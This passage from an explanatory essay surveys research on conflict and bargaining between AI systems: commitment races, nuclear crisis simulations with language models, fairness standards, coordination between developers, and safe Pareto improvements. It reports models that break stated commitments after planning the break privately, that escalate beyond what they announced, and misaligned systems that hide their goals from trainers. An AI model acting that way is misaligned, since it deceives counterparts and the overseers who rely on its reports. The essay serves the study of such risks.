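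He also proposes studying ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, where the target's ability to commit matters as much as the threatener's. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler compared three groups of countries that differ in how often they make concessions to terrorist kidnappers. In 2016 they estimated that successful negotiations by kidnappers had encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. This supports a public commitment never to pay, though the estimate comes from historical records, so other differences between the countries may explain part of it. A commitment to refuse works only if kidnappers believe it, and they may not if families and companies can pay in secret. If kidnappers take a hostage anyway and neither side gives in, the hostage suffers.

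### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's announcements only on the next turn, which is the kind of delay that makes a commitment race dangerous.

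Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that includes alerts and threats as well as attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

A reputation for honesty didn't necessarily prevent conflict. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low stakes, but once it escalated to the nuclear level, it usually did more than it had announced. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reliably promised restraint and showed it, but it lost all of those games to the other models because they learned that they could safely escalate. When there was a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won 75% of the time.

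Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. The evidence is a single game in which Claude played against itself, reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, yet they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two games used different scenarios, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

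The rules of Payne's games also favoured escalation, because the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory. Since no model could bind itself to anything, the games provide evidence about announcements and reputation, but little about the commitment devices that interest Clifton. *When Agents Lie (2026)* shows that announcements alone may be unreliable. Each of the three models it tested almost never broke its stated commitments in some of the six games but almost always did in others. When a model broke a commitment, it had usually described the deviation beforehand in its private plan.

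Models look less aggressive in *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 of them on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. They reached the socially best result 77% of the time in the 379 scenarios based on Chicken, compared with 47% for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the score defines the socially best result as the one with the highest total payoff. In Clifton's table, the total is zero whether both drivers swerve or only one gives way, so a score of this kind can count a successful threat as a success. Of the rule changes Cobben and colleagues tried to improve the results, mediation helped most.

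Small changes in wording can greatly alter the results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power that was already winning against a non-nuclear opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent told it to reason only in English, its rate in the English runs rose to 93%. GPT-5.2 recommended the strike almost every time in all four languages tested. Because results vary this much, Payne's 21 games in English can show that language models are capable of dangerous escalation, but not how often AI advisers would escalate in a real crisis.

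### Whether the research could make threats more likely

Clifton's warning that research like his could help extortionists applies most directly to work on credible commitment. Researchers could reduce this risk by focusing on devices that, like contract law, enforce agreements but not threats. But they would need a way to tell agreements from threats, and the conditional commitments described above contain both, because each offers a settlement and punishes anyone who refuses it.

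He is also concerned that people may apply idealised models of rationality too naively, and cites the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of American nuclear strategists in the Cold War. Kaplan describes a conversation about Vietnam between the Pentagon official John McNaughton and Thomas Schelling, the leading theorist of threats and commitment. They tried for more than an hour to work out what the United States should demand of North Vietnam in a bombing campaign and how they would know that it had worked. They found no plausible answer, and the United States went on to bomb North Vietnam for more than three years.

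A government would make a similar mistake if it took the random equilibrium in Chicken literally and concluded that making war more destructive would make a crisis safer. That would be true only if its rival had done the same calculation and neither side had already committed itself without the other knowing.

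## What developers and governments could do

Clifton looks for ways to shift the balance of AI power and curb commitment races. He also asks which policies would let AI systems inspect one another, if that would help, and whether engineers have to prepare for it early. He wants to know what made past mutual inspection schemes succeed, and refers readers to research on confidence-building measures, the steps rival states take to reassure each other.

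He also proposes studying when formal research has changed important decisions and when it has failed to. His examples are game theory in Cold War politics, cryptography in computer security, and mathematical proofs that a program does what it should. A company can adopt better encryption whatever its rivals do, but a bargaining method works only if it is compatible with the other side's.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges asked how developers could make their systems compatible. The article is the fullest follow-up to Clifton's governance questions, and Torges thanks Clifton for substantial contributions to it.

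### When both sides are fair

Suppose two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, the first gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. One principle is to maximise the total payoff, which favours Bach, 5 to 4. Another is to do the best for whoever is worse off, which favours Stravinsky. A third, named after the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two payoffs. This favours tossing a coin between the concerts, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Each principle is reasonable, but two people who follow different ones may end up at different concerts.

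Torges fears that AI systems could go to war in the same way. One system might offer to divide a territory with another that has committed to rejecting unfair offers to avoid being exploited. If their standards of fairness differ, an offer that seems generous to the first could seem unfair to the second and start a war. Systems may also begin with different assumptions about each other, so that one mistakes the other's serious threat for a bluff. Torges thinks both problems are much more likely between systems trained separately, because a system learns to get along with the partners it meets in training.

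He finds a parallel in the ultimatum game, a laboratory game in which people often reject unfair offers. Western students' average offers are usually 42% to 48% of the money, but averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Some studies also find that people cooperate less across cultures than within them. Torges considers this weak evidence, since people may simply distrust strangers.

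In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, including Clifton, tested the idea on small reinforcement learning agents. Separately trained agents still cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. But in a repeated version of the concert game, separate training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

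The researchers also built a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Each agent can collect coins of its own colour alone, but the agents can pick up a shared coin only by moving onto it together. Always collecting shared coins produces the largest total reward but benefits one agent more. Some agents aimed for the largest total, while others also tried to limit inequality by letting the disadvantaged agent take some coins for itself. Flexible agents accepted either standard and switched when they detected their partner was following the other one.

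In the table, a score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means that cooperation failed. The rows show the standard of the agent in one role, and the columns show the standard of its partner in the other role.

| | Largest total | Less inequality | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
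| **Flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different standards of fairness did very badly in one arrangement of roles (0.12) but well in the other (0.92). They probably clash only when the disadvantaged agent is the one that cares about inequality. That agent would take coins as compensation, and its partner would mistake this for cheating and punish it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners who were only following another fair standard.

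Flexibility raised the worst score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. But a flexible agent yields to a partner that accepts only one standard, so a developer who expects other systems to be flexible has a reason to build an inflexible one.

These agents were tiny by today's standards, and each had full information about the other's goal. The researchers also discarded some runs of the concert game in which agents trained for the largest total learned the equal outcome instead. The experiment shows how fair agents can fail to cooperate, but it doesn't measure how often advanced AI systems would.

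*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a test with GPT-3.5, an old language model. The researchers trained one copy on American driving rules, which required moving right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which required moving left. When an ambulance approached from behind, the two copies blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The problem was easier than bargaining, because neither driver had anything to gain from one side of the road. The researchers had also created the disagreement deliberately. Current models from rival companies learn from much of the same human writing and might share more of their ideas of fairness. Pairing them in games like the ones Stastny and colleagues designed would show whether they do.

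### Why developers might agree more easily than their successors

Developers could leave this problem to later, more capable AI systems, but Torges doubts that those systems would find it easy. Any rule for choosing between standards of fairness will favour one side, so the two sides have to bargain over the rule. A rule for settling that dispute would raise the same problem.

Today's developers have the advantage of not knowing who will benefit. Suppose two developers must choose a concert for their systems before they know which system will get which seat. Bach is then worth an average of 2.5 to each developer and Stravinsky is worth 2, so both prefer Bach. Once they know the seats, the developer whose system has the worse seat would prefer Stravinsky.

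Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the largest possible share. He also draws on the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who don't know the full range of possible deals explore it together, while those who know it hold out for the deal that suits them best.

This advantage may not last, because the company leading the race can already guess that its system will have a strong bargaining position, and will favour standards that reward one. Torges also wants to make developers more aware of the problem, and they could then learn which standards would benefit them. His argument is therefore a reason to reach an agreement early, while the lead still passes between companies.

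### Compatible systems or one joint system

Developers could keep their systems separate but make them compatible, for example by agreeing on how to reward the systems in training, on common instructions for the people who supervise them, or on written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could instead build a single system together, so there would be no separate AI systems to bargain with each other.

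Torges tends to prefer a joint system on altruistic grounds, because it removes the problem completely and the developers would find it harder to back out. But they would still have to agree on what the system should pursue, and their cooperation might speed up AI development. A joint project would also concentrate power, which is dangerous.

He expects developers would often choose compatible systems because they are easier to manage. An agreement on compatible standards is largely self-enforcing, since a developer that abandoned the standard would itself risk a damaging conflict. Merging two organisations takes much more work. Torges knew of no case of rivals merging to solve a coordination problem of this kind, though they often agree on technical standards. Countries built the CERN particle physics laboratory and the International Space Station together mainly to share costs and expertise.

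Whether developers agree depends partly on how they compete. If one is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its choice. If the race is close, each may commit to a choice before seeing what the others have done. If companies release new versions repeatedly, each can tolerate failed cooperation for a while in the hope that its rival will give in.

Torges suggests several ways to help:

- **Awareness.** Researchers could create benchmarks that show machine learning engineers how separately trained systems fail to cooperate.
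- **Negotiating forums.** Standards bodies and groups such as the Partnership on AI could bring developers together and let them trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. Agreements on easier matters could build trust first.
- **Tests between laboratories.** Developers could train their systems together or enter them in tournaments. Regulators could also require tests of each new system against existing ones in a sealed environment.
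- **Joint projects.** Developers could agree to combine their efforts if the race became very close. OpenAI's charter contains a promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start assisting a careful rival that is close to AGI.

Torges doesn't fully endorse all of these proposals. Mandatory tests could make the race worse, because later developers would have to adapt to whichever system came first. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree on, and a company's new leaders may not value an agreement their predecessors made. He describes his models as illustrations and leaves open whether agreements to build a joint system would be good overall.

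Tests between laboratories look like the best place to start, because they don't require developers to agree on what is fair and they would show whether the problem exists in current systems. A voluntary tournament would also avoid letting the first company set the standard for everyone else.

### Whether alignment would be enough

The simplest objection is that AI alignment would solve the problem. If AI systems faithfully do what their operators want, and the operators don't want a catastrophic war, the systems should avoid one. Torges accepts that this would work if the systems had identical goals and both knew it.

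But systems aligned with different operators can have different goals. Torges gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have considered a total nuclear war a moral catastrophe but still came close to starting one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also warns that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous outcomes even if their objectives are very similar.

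*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), by Clifton's group at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes three ways in which aligned systems might still cause conflicts that no operator would endorse after careful reflection. Developers could lock in designs that cannot share information or make credible commitments. AI systems could unintentionally corrupt their operators' values. A catastrophe could also leave the operators unable to correct a system that had misunderstood them.

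The analysis excludes wars that people knowingly order. A better bargaining method cannot stop a government that wants to fight, so preventing those wars is a political task.

### Whether capable AI would solve bargaining itself

Another objection is that more intelligent systems will bargain better than people can teach them to. Cooperation is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system has a strong reason to learn it. People with aligned AI assistants would also be much better able than today's researchers to design cooperative successor systems.

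Clifton agreed with much of this in a 2021 reply for the Center on Long-Term Risk. But alignment may fail early, before anyone has such assistants. Even if it succeeds, the first aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, and may already have habits that prevent agreement. Competition could also push developers to build highly capable AI without first using weaker systems to make it safe, or leave too little time to work on cooperation.

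According to the 2022 analysis, very capable systems could prevent some conflicts by revealing private information and making credible commitments, although doing so might be risky early in a race or too hard to compute. These abilities would not be enough if the systems failed to coordinate, as in the concert game, or if they liked conflict.

This disagreement is largely about timing. Leaving the problem to capable and trustworthy assistants is sensible if they arrive well before anyone makes a commitment that can't be undone, but they will be too late if the dangerous commitments come first. Even without knowing which will come first, developers can reduce the risk by not giving early systems the power to make irreversible commitments.

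### Whether other safety work matters more

The editor of the *Alignment Newsletter* would prioritize technical work on AI that is merely indifferent to people. In the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's preface, another reader replied that parts of Clifton's agenda also apply to indifferent AI. For example, many safety methods rely on people supervising a system, and those people need to know when to trust its commitments. The editor still would not recommend working on those parts.

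Clifton argued in 2021 that it should be easier to prevent catastrophic conflict alone than to prevent it and also get everything else we want from AI. Very few people were working on the problem, so even a small effort could teach researchers a lot. But he recognised that general safety research might be the best way to prevent conflict too, and that it could be harder to stop misaligned systems from fighting than to prevent misalignment.

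For someone without a special concern about s-risks, the editor's view is more convincing for most technical research, because an indifferent AI can do enormous harm without any rival. It is a weaker argument against agreements between developers, since making one system safer does little to make two systems compatible.

### Misaligned and near-miss systems

Standards for bargaining help only if AI systems use them, and a misaligned system may not. Clifton's question about near misses and alien goals therefore matters here. A near miss may not be safer than alien goals, because a system with distorted human values might keep people alive in terrible conditions. Clifton told a commenter that attempts to align AI with human values could lead to "very bad near misses", and that people focused on s-risks might give this more weight than others do.

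He also asks whether developers will release misaligned systems alongside aligned ones, or whether aligned systems will gradually lose their original goals. The answer affects what governments should do, because tests before release might catch a system that is misaligned from the start, but a system whose goals change later requires monitoring throughout its use.

The 2022 analysis suggests that developers could make even a misaligned system less dangerous. Broad changes to its early training might stop it from becoming spiteful or reckless before it learns to hide its real goals from its trainers. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since studied whether training models on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss makes them spiteful. As of its 2025 review, it had not published the results.

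### Recommendations to governments

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* contains the most detailed governance proposals of any project Clifton took part in. He helped organise and edit the report and co-led its section on conflict. Alan Chan led the governance section, so its recommendations are not Clifton's, and the report notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

It recommends that governments pay for research on risks from interacting AI systems and help companies test their models together. Without that help, companies may refuse to run joint tests because they don't want to reveal commercial secrets. Government help would be a practical way to carry out Torges's proposal for tests between laboratories. Governments might also support systems for identifying AI agents, reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions, because companies may not build enough of these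 themselves.

The report also discusses restrictions. Developers might avoid training methods that reward deception, and regulators could copy the circuit breakers that stop trading when share prices move sharply. For AI negotiators, these would give people time to intervene, but only if the systems had not already made a binding threat. The report's list of research subjects includes limiting AI systems' power to make commitments, which is close to Clifton's question about curbing commitment races.

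Such rules are hard to apply across borders, and international oversight of AI has been slow, according to the report. They also differ in how much checking they require. If Torges is right, developers will mostly keep to compatible standards out of self-interest. A cap on AI capabilities, such as the one Goldstein proposes, gives each state a reason to cheat, so its rivals would need a way to verify compliance.

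In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check whether states are complying with such agreements. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. These methods could reveal how a state uses its chips, but not what its AI systems have privately committed to do.

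### Safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements, which CLR now works on, don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains the idea with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding always gives 8 to the first player and nothing to the second. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives them more, but conceding produces a large total payoff that the two could share.

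Before they play, they sign a binding agreement. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the combination determines what they actually do.

| Written choices | Usual payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
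| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should play the same way. Neither does worse than in the original game, whatever they write down. Both can therefore sign even if each is convinced the other will swerve.

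The agreement makes conflict less harmful but doesn't eliminate it. It also requires that the players be able to bind themselves and transfer payoffs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to AI systems that can read each other's code. If their first choices lead to conflict, the programs renegotiate. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player is guaranteed at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. In Clifton's version of Chicken, neither driver would lose more than 1.

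In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began drafting policies that would ask AI companies to make their systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and it planned to develop them into practical requests in 2026. It has also studied how such efforts could backfire. As of December 2026, its *Research* page listed three reasons an AI system might refuse to take part: its rivals may demand more from it if conflict becomes less damaging, it may want to appear aggressive, or the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt. That disagreement would resemble the problem of the two concerts, but with less at stake.

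The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has narrowed its priorities since Clifton wrote his agenda. Its archived *Priority areas* (2020) included AI governance as a separate field, with Torges's article as the example. CLR now focuses on safe Pareto improvements and on preventing AI that wants to cause suffering. It describes the 2020 agenda as still influential, especially for its work on safe Pareto improvements. It also plans to test whether current models reason or behave in ways that would prevent them from using such improvements.
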